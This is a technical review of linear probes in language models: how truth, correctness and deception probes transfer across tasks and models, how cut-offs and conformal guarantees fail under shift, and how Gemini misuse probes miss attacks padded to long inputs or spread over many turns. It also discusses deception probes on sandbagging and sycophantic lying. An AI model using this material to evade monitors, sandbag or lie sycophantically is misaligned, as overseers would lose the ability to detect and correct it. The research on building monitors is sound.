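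One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions, each with an answer to judge and facts relevant to it. For example, "December is during the winter for New York" counts against the answer that New York's shortest day is in June. They scored each answer with no facts before it, after the relevant facts, after unrelated facts, and after facts whose characters had been replaced with random ones.

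The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, at the layer where each probe is most accurate. The average probability without premises is 0.50. The last two columns give the size of the change caused by irrelevant text as a multiple of the change caused by the relevant facts.

| Probe and training data | After supporting facts | After contradicting facts | Unrelated facts | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
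| Logistic regression, no premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Difference of means, no premises | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, with premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means, with premises | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

For the logistic regression trained without premises, random characters change the score about as much as real evidence does. On the other dataset, of picture descriptions, both kinds of probe have a ratio of about 1 when trained without premises, meaning that irrelevant text has about as much effect as relevant text. Training with premises lowers the ratios, but irrelevant text still has more than half the effect of relevant text.

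These ratios ignore the direction of the change. Relevant facts usually move the score in the right direction, while irrelevant text may raise some scores and lower others. Nonsense is therefore less reliable than evidence at moving scores the right way, but it adds noise that can move a score across a cut-off. Some of this noise may come from the template, since the random characters apparently still appear in a sentence that labels them "correct".

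Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for the premises towards "false" along the probe direction. The probability of the answers supported by the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. So when a model represents one sentence as false, a probe's score on the next can change.

### A good ranking with a useless cut-off

A probe can rank answers as well as before under all of these changes and still stop working as a detector. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and it accepts any answer that scores above 0. Its AUROC is 0.92, and it accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones.

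If all scores fall by 2 on a new task, the AUROC is still 0.92 because the order is unchanged, but only 16% of correct answers pass. If the scores rise by 2, nearly all correct answers pass, but so do 84% of wrong ones.

Subtracting the new task's average score, much as Ichmoukhamedov and Martens do with activations, corrects a shift in scores without any labels. But it works only if the share of correct answers is the same as in training. If the scores haven't shifted but only 10% of the new answers are correct, compared with half in training, the average is −0.8. Subtracting it raises every score by 0.8, and the share of wrong answers that pass increases from 16% to 42%.

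Shifts also worsen a probe's calibration, the match between its probabilities and the share of answers that are right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the calibrated probability for a score $s$ in the example is $\sigma(2s)$. After all scores fall by 2, an answer that scores 0 gets a probability of 0.5, although 98% of such answers are right. A change in the share of correct answers also worsens calibration, even if no scores move. If only one answer in ten is right, an answer that scores 1 still gets a probability of 0.88, but only 45% of such answers are right.

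Even without a shift, a probe with a high AUROC can perform poorly at the cut-off that matters. Anyone who monitors a popular chatbot will want to limit the share of harmless requests that the probe flags (the false-alarm rate), so the useful measure is the share of harmful requests it catches at that rate (its recall). Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires a cut-off of about 1.33, which catches only 37% of the harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a million requests would produce about 370 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

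### Long inputs to a deployed model

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in probes built to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed probes that Google has since deployed. The probes detect misuse rather than truth or correctness, but the study gives unusually detailed error rates under realistic changes in input.

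Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested on prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. Each probe's cut-off was set on short prompts, with a false alarm on an ordinary request counting ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads and judges the text itself.

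| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
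| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 points above ordinary text. The attack raises the average by 5 points in a 200-token prompt but by only 0.001 in a million-token one. An attention probe can in principle give the harmless text almost no weight, but this one's training data never contained so much of it, and the probe still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

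Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring passage avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the cut-off by chance, and tokens behave independently, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts will trigger a false alarm, compared with 59% of 900,000-token prompts. The linear probe scored by its highest moving average has this problem, flagging 13.6% of ordinary long inputs.

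The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token matters less. It misses only 3.0% of long attacks, although it was trained without long inputs. The ordinary attention probe does slightly better when trained on long inputs, but that training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

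A probe's design also affected its error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the one that did best on validation data typically lowered the weighted error by 0.003, whereas switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025.

The error rates can't show how much of the failure on long inputs comes from the cut-off score. The ordinary attention probe flags no harmless long inputs at all, which suggests that scores fell for both attacks and harmless inputs. A lower cut-off might have recovered many of the missed attacks, but checking this would require the AUROC on long inputs alone.

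The rolling-window probe still misses 26% of multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several turns, even though the training data included synthetic examples of them. This is possibly because the malicious intent builds up gradually, so no short passage stands out. The linear probe with the moving average misses only 5.4%, but it flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Judging from the percentages, there seem to be only 61 of these conversations, so small differences in that column mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash also makes many mistakes here, so the task is hard even for a large model that reads the text.

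Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide.

### False alarms on ordinary requests

Harmless requests about the same subject as harmful ones are the most obvious source of false alarms. The rolling-window probe flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests, but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax data breach. Kramár and colleagues accept this higher rate, and count a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

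Requests unrelated to the label can also set off a probe. A lie detector trained on true and false statements in Mistral-7B responds when the model writes fiction, which is made up, but also when it writes correct code or does simple reasoning. It reacts more strongly to a function that prints "do as i say" ten times than to one that prints "hello world". The probe may be detecting that the model is doing something other than recalling familiar text.

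Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on code and reasoning. If a probe trained on recall scores all reasoning as slightly dishonest, its scores will all shift in the same direction when the task changes from recall to reasoning. This could be one reason why probes trained on trivia rank answers to sums well but have the cut-off in the wrong place.

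### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. Azizian and colleagues used it to limit the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts as correct. For a probe score $f(h)$ and a cut-off $\tau$, the guarantee is

$$P(f(h) > \tau \mid \text{the answer is wrong}) \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit, 0.3 in their experiment.

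The standard method takes $n$ wrong answers that the probe wasn't trained on, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off. With nine wrong answers and a limit of $\alpha = 0.3$, this is the seventh score. A new wrong answer's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten gaps below, between and above the nine scores. Three of those gaps are above the seventh, so the chance of accepting the new answer is 30%.

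This guarantee holds even for a useless probe, though such a probe also accepts only about 30% of the correct answers. The argument assumes that the new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other nine, so that every position in the order is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this assumption.

In the earlier example with scores around 1 and −1, a limit of 0.3 puts the cut-off at about −0.48, and 93% of correct answers pass. If all scores then rise by 2, the guarantee fails badly because 93% of wrong answers pass. If they fall by 2, fewer than 1% of wrong answers pass, but only 30% of correct answers pass.

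Azizian and colleagues compared the default cut-off with standard conformal prediction and a variant designed for several tasks, using probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. The table gives averages over the test tasks, along with the 80th percentile for wrong answers.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted | 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
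| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Standard conformal prediction meets the limit on average but not on every task. In about a fifth of the tests, it accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers, so someone using the probe on one new task can't rely on the average.

The adjusted cut-off accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the default. Moving the cut-off can't do both on a single task, so it must have moved up for some tasks and down for others.

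The multi-task variant stays below the limit much more reliably, but it rejects 76% of correct answers. Based on these averages, if half of all answers were correct and a system showed only the answers that the probe accepts, it would withhold about five answers in six. Roughly 73% of the answers it showed would be correct, compared with 60% for the default cut-off.

Azizian and colleagues attribute this loss to the probe's direction, which does not match the new task. A poor direction does limit how many correct answers the probe can accept at a given error rate, but the cut-off is also stricter than necessary. The multi-task variant accepts only 9% of wrong answers when the limit is 30%.

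Recalibrating the cut-off on labelled wrong answers from the new task would restore the standard guarantee. Even nine would be enough for the guarantee to hold on average, though a cut-off based on so few would vary a lot from one sample to the next. Recalibrating can fix a misplaced cut-off, but improving a poor ranking requires a new probe direction.

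## Whether findings from one model repeat in others

Researchers can check a finding in a second model by repeating the experiment with a new probe trained on that model's activations. They can also apply the original probe to the second model, which is harder because models use different coordinates. Suppose correctness shows up in the first entry of model A's activations and the second entry of model B's. Training a probe on each model gives the directions (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. Both probes work in their own models, but A's probe can't detect correctness in B. So a finding can repeat in every model even if no probe trained on one model works unchanged in another.

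### What a single model can show

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) is a typical single-model study. It trains a linear probe on Qwen3-4B to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its solution to a programming task will work. The probe has an AUROC of 0.842 after correcting for prompt length, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

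*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* gives good evidence of a signal in Qwen3-4B. The result held over many random splits of the tasks, but this tests only how much it depends on the choice of tasks. Findings from one model can refute a universal claim, such as that probes never transfer from trivia to arithmetic, but they can't show that the best layer, the probe direction or the pattern of transfer is the same in other models. The paper lists repeating the work in other open models as a next step.

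For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. If a share $p$ of all models show some pattern, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen models all show it is $p^n$. Six successes out of six have a chance below 5% only if

$$p < 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the pattern could still be absent from nearly 40% of models. One success out of one rules out only shares below 5%.

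Real collections of models are weaker evidence than this because nobody picks them at random. For example, all six reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested descend from Llama or Qwen models.

Most of the main studies now use several models but often check only their central claim in all of them. Ying and colleagues report the near-perfect fit between weighted similarity and transfer for Llama-3.3-70B, and the steering results for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) measured transfer in four sizes of Gemma 3 but tried a remedy for unusual writing styles in only two. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters.

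| Study | Families | Sizes | Results for more than one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 | 7–70 | Transfer in three models, steering in two |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 7–70 | Transfer from trivia in six |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama, Mistral | 7–8 | Transfer between ten datasets in four |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama, Qwen | 1.5–70 | Transfer between mathematics and logic in six |
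| Poulis and colleagues | Llama, Gemma | 2–9 | Transfer from simple facts to harder tasks in four |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | 7–32 | Comparison of self-probes and external probes in four |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama, Qwen | 3–70 | Transfer between kinds of truth in two, effect of chat training in five |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek, GPT-OSS | 120 and 671 | Transfer between exam questions in two |
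| Kumar | Gemma 3 | 1–27 | Transfer between kinds of deception in four |

### The best layer

Probes usually work best in the middle layers of a model or later, but the best layer varies a lot between models and between tasks. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia works best near the top layer when tested on trivia, but halfway up when tested on questions about Olympic medals. Ying and colleagues chose a layer about two-fifths of the way up the same model to detect whether statements are true.

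Some of the variation is also noise. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer for detecting deception was typically 50% of the way up in the 1B model, 18% in the 4B, 65% in the 12B and 42% in the 27B. But the 95% interval for the 27B model runs from 15% to 98%, and the one for the 4B model is even wider. The probes' best scores are all at least 0.998, so many layers are probably almost equally good, and which one scores highest is close to arbitrary.

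*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fixes a layer about 44% of the way up the model in advance instead of searching for the best one. It tests probes for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model lacks an answer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. In every model, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over the three concepts, is within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. The middle looks like a sensible default when the training and test data are similar. It's a less certain choice for transfer, because Poulis and colleagues found that layers with equally good in-distribution scores can differ greatly on negated statements.

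### Which transfers repeat

Probes transfer between sets of factual questions fairly consistently across models. In all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe trained on trivia beat chance on the other factual datasets, though by very different margins.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports less consistent results for correctness probes in a small Llama, a small Gemma and a small Qwen model. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets and tested on the other two. The paper measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds the baseline of always guessing the more common label. In Llama, this margin averages 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 after transfer, so about 81% of it remains. The corresponding figures are −54% for Gemma and −14% for Qwen, so in those models the transferred probes did worse on average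 than the baseline.

The paper links Llama's advantage to a stage of its training that targets factuality and refusals. The reports on the other two models don't describe such a stage. This guess is plausible, but the three models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test it. The measure also penalises probes with a misplaced cut-off, and we have seen trivia-trained probes rank new questions well while classifying them no better than chance. So the directions in Gemma and Qwen might transfer better than these figures suggest.

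Transfer scores can vary even within one model. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH had AUROCs of 0.662, 0.540 and 0.656 respectively. Probes trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K scored higher at every setting, but their lead ranged from under 0.04 to almost 0.19. The model's weights were the same at all three settings, so some of the differences between models in other studies may come from how the researchers ran the models.

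Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's multiple-choice answer. When probes trained on MMLU were tested on GPQA-Diamond, they were 67.8% accurate in DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% accurate in GPT-OSS-120B. Both figures are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the accuracy in either model would have been a misleading estimate of the accuracy in the other.

### Does transfer improve with size?

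Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalise better in larger models. They compared Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and plotted the activations for statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" along the directions in which they vary most. In the 7B model, the statements cluster by superficial features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but the direction for "larger than" is opposite to the one for "smaller than". In the 70B model, the two directions line up. Larger models may therefore represent truth more abstractly, though they acknowledge that they tested only one family of models.

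Their finding about types of probe also depends on model size. The difference-of-means direction was far better than logistic regression at making the 13B model accept false translations, but the gap was smaller in the 70B model (0.81 against 0.61). Logistic regression was slightly better at making the 70B model reject true translations (1.00 against 0.95).

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also find the widest transfer in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where probes work well on the greatest number of pairs of training and test datasets. They call its correctness signal the strongest and most consistent, but the trivia-trained probe's scores are more mixed. The 70B model scores highest on medals, at 0.770 against 0.680 for the next best model. It comes second to last on birth years and plain arithmetic, and last on GSM8K. Because the researchers tested only one model of this size, they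 can't separate the effect of its size from that of its training.

Kumar found that deception probes did not transfer steadily better from one dataset to another in larger models. The three datasets contain lies told on instruction, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. The average AUROC over the six possible transfers between them is 0.532 in the 1B model, 0.545 in the 4B, 0.575 in the 12B and 0.418 in the 27B.

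Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become increasingly separate as models grow. However, the average score rises until 12B, so this conclusion depends heavily on the 27B model. Separate directions should also give scores near 0.5, but the lowest score in the 27B model is 0.147. Reversing the probe's ranking would change that score to 0.853, so the probe detects a strong signal with the wrong sign.

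An apparent effect of size can also come from the training data. Kumar's ordinary probes failed more often in larger models when the model wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's, and did no better than chance in the 27B model. The larger model's disadvantage disappeared when Kumar added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others. The mean AUROC was then 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model.

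### Before and after chat training

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to produce a chat model that answers questions and follows instructions. Researchers can therefore compare models that share an architecture and most of their training.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying, where a model switches its answer to agree with a supposed expert. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The best layer was the same before and after chat training in every base-chat pair for which the researchers report it.

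They suggest that chat training makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The fall in AUROC also appears in a smaller Llama pair. In two Qwen pairs, it appears only when the probes have a much stronger penalty on large weights than in the main experiments, so the finding is less robust outside Llama.

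Another possible explanation is that the two tests differ in their examples as well as their activations. The sycophancy examples depend on which questions make a model change its answer, and these may differ between a base model and its chat version. Running both models on the same text would help separate these effects, although some of the text would then no longer reflect the behaviour of the model reading it.

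### Deception probes in five small models

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes in Llama-3.3-70B. In August 2026, one researcher tested such probes in three Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. All five models processed the same responses, which Llama-3.3-70B had written in three situations: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The researcher trained a new probe for each model and dataset.

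The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, on unseen examples from the training dataset. The mean was 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

That average combines two kinds of failure. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with scores from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52, close to guessing.

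The difference in format may explain the reversal. The role-play responses are free text, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Even in the 1B model, a probe trained on sandbagging scores at least 0.99 on unseen sandbagging examples, so it may be detecting an easy cue unrelated to deception. Because all five models processed the same text, a quirk of that text could reverse the ranking in all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across five separate experiments would be.

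This is one person's study of small models. It used only 84 honest role-play dialogues and probed each model at one relative depth. None of the five models wrote the responses, so the probes measured how a model represents another model's deception rather than its own. The results don't contradict Apollo's scores for the 70B model, but they show that in the smaller models, a high score within one dataset is a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers.

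### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these studies have 70 billion parameters or fewer and are at least a year old. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion but dates from January 2025. The strongest systems today are proprietary, so outside researchers can't record their activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such systems or to mixture-of-experts models.

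In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Researchers have already trained useful probes on models with this design, including DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-OSS models.

In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) report results for OLMoE-1B-7B and the recent Gemma-4-26B. Their detector predicts whether an answer contains false or unsupported claims. It uses summaries of the model's internal state, including which experts the router picks, rather than raw activations. They trained it on questions about current events from 2024 and 2025, then tested it on questions from 2026 and four other datasets. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.912 in Gemma and 0.882 in OLMoE. An earlier detector, HaluNet, averaged 0.901 in Gemma and 0.851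 in OLMoE. HaluNet is closer to an ordinary probe, though it combines activations with token probabilities.

Transfer between factual datasets thus seems to extend to these models, but the individual signals behind it don't repeat well from one model to the other. A measure of how evenly the model uses its experts scored 0.824 in Gemma and 0.599 in OLMoE. A measure of redundancy in the activations scored 0.722 in Gemma and 0.817 in OLMoE.

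Simple cues may also inflate some of the detectors' scores. For two of the datasets, the models answered each question both with and without supporting evidence, so a detector could do well partly by recognising which answers had evidence. On Natural Questions, a different dataset, perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.051 in OLMoE. Reversing the perplexity ranking would give 0.949, better than the 0.926 of Fonseca and colleagues' best detector overall. Perplexity's AUROC averaged 0.172 over the five datasets in OLMoE and 0.608 in Gemma, so even the direction of this cue may not carry over to a new model.

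## Applying one model's probe to another model

A probe's weights don't fit a model whose activations have a different width, and matching widths aren't enough to make the probe work. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. On trivia questions, the copied probes had a mean AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were trained on. On safety labels, the copied probes' mean was 0.497. On a third task, in which the model judges whether its own reply is safe, their mean was 0.639, but the scores were very unstable.

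The results behind these averages vary widely. On science questions, probes for the correct answer had an average AUROC of 0.196 when copied from Llama to Mistral and 0.590 when copied the other way. An arbitrary direction can easily produce such scores, because even a small overlap with the right direction changes AUROC a lot when the classes are far apart.

Training doesn't tie a particular entry of the activation vector to a particular meaning. In principle, one could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its weights to match without changing the text it produces. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same axes.

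### Learning a translation between models

One remedy is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. To move a probe from model A to model B, run the same unlabelled texts through both, and fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ so that $h_A \approx M h_B + b$. A's probe can then score B's translated activations:

$$w_A \cdot (M h_B + b) = (M^\top w_A)\cdot h_B + w_A \cdot b$$

The result is another linear probe, with the direction $M^\top w_A$. The last term is the same for every input, so it affects the choice of cut-off but not the AUROC. For example, if A's activations have two entries, B's have three, and A's first entry always equals B's third, then a probe on A with the direction (2, 0) translates to a probe on B with the direction (0, 0, 2).

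Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of small and large models in the same family. They trained the maps in both directions together, penalising any change in an activation after it was translated to the other model and back. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on translated Pythia-160M activations as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. Both models are tiny and learned from the same data, so this is close to the easiest possible case for transfer.

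*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tries a harder one, with maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It fits them on 12,800 unlabelled excerpts from Wikipedia and measures the share of the above-chance signal that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUROC of transferred probe} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC of target-trained probe} - 0.5}$$

For truthfulness and sentiment, the translated probes keep between 81% and 91%, depending on the pair of models. Probes for whether the model lacks an answer keep between 89% and 96%, but in most of the "lacks an answer" examples the model answers that it doesn't know, so these probes largely predict abstentions rather than mistakes.

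The share of signal kept understates the loss when the target-trained probe is nearly perfect. If that probe scores 0.97 and the translated probe keeps 85% of the signal, the translated probe scores 0.90 and puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 3%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also measures the distance between the classes in standard deviations, and by that measure the translated truthfulness and sentiment probes keep only 65% to 79%.

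Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer steering interventions, which change what a model does. Steering interventions seem harder to transfer than probes. In 11 of the 12 comparisons in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the steering direction kept a smaller share of its effect after transfer than the probe kept of its signal.

Learned maps become inconvenient with many models, because moving probes freely among six models takes 30 maps. ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented in 2025, needs only one learned part per model. According to Bakker and Louizos, this part is a linear adapter that converts the model's activations to a common format, and one shared network makes the predictions for all the models. The network is a vision transformer, a design made for images, and is trained on labelled activations from several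 models and datasets. A new model needs its own adapter but can use the same network.

### Measuring angles to shared examples

An anchored representation describes an activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. It requires no learning for the new model. Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 as "relative representations", and Bakker and Louizos apply it to probes.

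If the anchors are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the anchored representation of an input $x$ at one layer is

$$r(x) = \big[\,s(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

Here is an example with two anchors and two models of different widths.

| Input | Activation in model A | Activation in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
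| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 5, 0) |
| New question | (√3, 1) | (0, 1, √3) |

In both models, the new question is at 30 degrees to the first anchor and 60 degrees to the second. Its anchored representation is therefore (30, 60) in both, so a probe trained on A's angles gives it the same score in A and B.

Rotating or rescaling the whole activation space leaves the angles unchanged, so a probe would transfer perfectly if B's activations were a rotated copy of A's. Real models aren't exact copies, so the transfer score also depends on how similarly the two models arrange the same examples.

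The useful layer may differ between models, so Bakker and Louizos avoid choosing one. They join the activations from all $L$ layers into a single long vector,

$$g(x) = \big[\,h_0(x),\ h_1(x),\ \dots,\ h_{L-1}(x)\,\big],$$

and measure the angles between these vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, $g(x)$ has 131,072 entries, but with 300 anchors the probe receives only 300 numbers. The layers aren't rescaled first, so those with the longest activation vectors count most. In their tests, this version did about as well as one that uses a single layer chosen on validation data, so its main advantage is convenience.

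Moving a probe then takes four steps:

1. Choose anchors from the training data, such as 300 trivia questions, and run them through the source model.
2. Train a logistic regression on the source model's angles and labels, then freeze it.
3. Run the same anchors through the target model and store their activations. This step needs no labels.
4. For each new input, compute the target model's angles and apply the frozen probe.

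### How much of the signal survives

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of prediction. For multiple-choice trivia, the probe reads the end of the prompt and predicts which option is correct. For safety, it predicts whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, will label the model's reply as unsafe. For MATH, it uses the average activation over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right.

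The trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of these solved too few MATH problems to train a probe, so the mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

Bakker and Louizos took each model in turn as the target and used probes from the others. To choose among these probes without labels from the target, they tested each one on the other source models. When Gemma was the target on MATH, for example, they tested each of the probes from Llama, Qwen and OLMo on the other two models, then applied the probe with the best average score to Gemma. This method raised the mean transfer score from 0.752 to 0.780 on MATH and from 0.811 to 0.864 on BeaverTails, one of the two safety datasets, but it requires labels for every source model.

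The table gives the mean AUROC over target models. The trivia rows are for questions with two options.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
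| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.88 for MATH and (0.731 − 0.5) / (0.891 − 0.5) = 0.59 for TruthfulQA. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% on average, but they average over the datasets within each kind of task, which hides the lower figure for TruthfulQA.

Transfer hurts performance more at the strict cut-offs needed for monitoring. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, anchored probes catch 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies in their own model but only 64% after transfer. On Toxic-chat, the share caught falls from 66% to 53%. A 10% false-alarm rate is still far too high for most deployed systems.

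### Predicting the right option is not predicting an error

The near-perfect scores on MMLU and SciQ are less relevant to error detection than they look, because the trivia probe predicts whether the correct option is A or B, which is the same for every model. It doesn't predict whether the model will choose the wrong option.

When a model is accurate, the option it chooses is usually correct, and that choice is easy to detect. Probes trained to predict the model's choice scored between 0.983 and 0.999 after transfer. If the correct answer is equally often A and B, a probe that detects only the model's choice has an AUROC roughly equal to the model's accuracy. The six models' accuracy averaged 95.8% on SciQ, 87.4% on MMLU and 68.8% on TruthfulQA, so such a probe would score about 0.96, 0.87 and 0.69.

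The actual transferred probes score somewhat higher, at 0.993, 0.962 and 0.731. They could score higher by also detecting how strongly the model favours its choice, since weakly favoured choices are wrong more often. The rank correlation between a target model's accuracy and the average score of the probes transferred to it is 0.976, which fits this explanation well.

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which answers only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Probes trained on other models average 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on the model itself works well. That probe must be using something the model's answers don't reflect, which might be a real sign of truth or a difference in wording between the dataset's true and false answers. A classifier that reads only the text would help distinguish these, but Bakker and Louizos don't report one.

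MATH is the better test of whether a correctness probe transfers, because its labels record whether the model itself solved the problem. The transferred probe matches an ordinary probe trained on the target model, even though it needs no labels from that model. But it may be detecting the problem's difficulty. External probes, which read another model's activations, predict a model's success on mathematics about as well as probes that read its own. A problem's angles to 300 other mathematics problems probably contain a lot of information about its type, and therefore about how hard it is.

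### Other families and sizes

Bakker and Louizos then fixed their choice of probes and applied them to models outside the original pools. On trivia, the probes transferred as well as before, with average scores of 0.902 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.936 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.944 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The safety results vary more. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probes scored 0.876 for OLMo, 0.726 for Gemma and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached only 0.731, so the task accounts for much of that model's low score. Transfer lowered the score more for Gemma, whose own probe reached 0.869. The BeaverTails scores are too noisy to interpret because these models rarely give unsafe replies. At OLMo's rate of 1%, a test set of 200 replies contains about two unsafe ones.

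Transfer fails most clearly on GPT-OSS mathematics, where the transferred probe scored 0.524 and a probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787. A smaller training set gave almost the same result (0.531 and 0.785). GPT-OSS's activations therefore contain a signal about correctness that the transferred probe misses.

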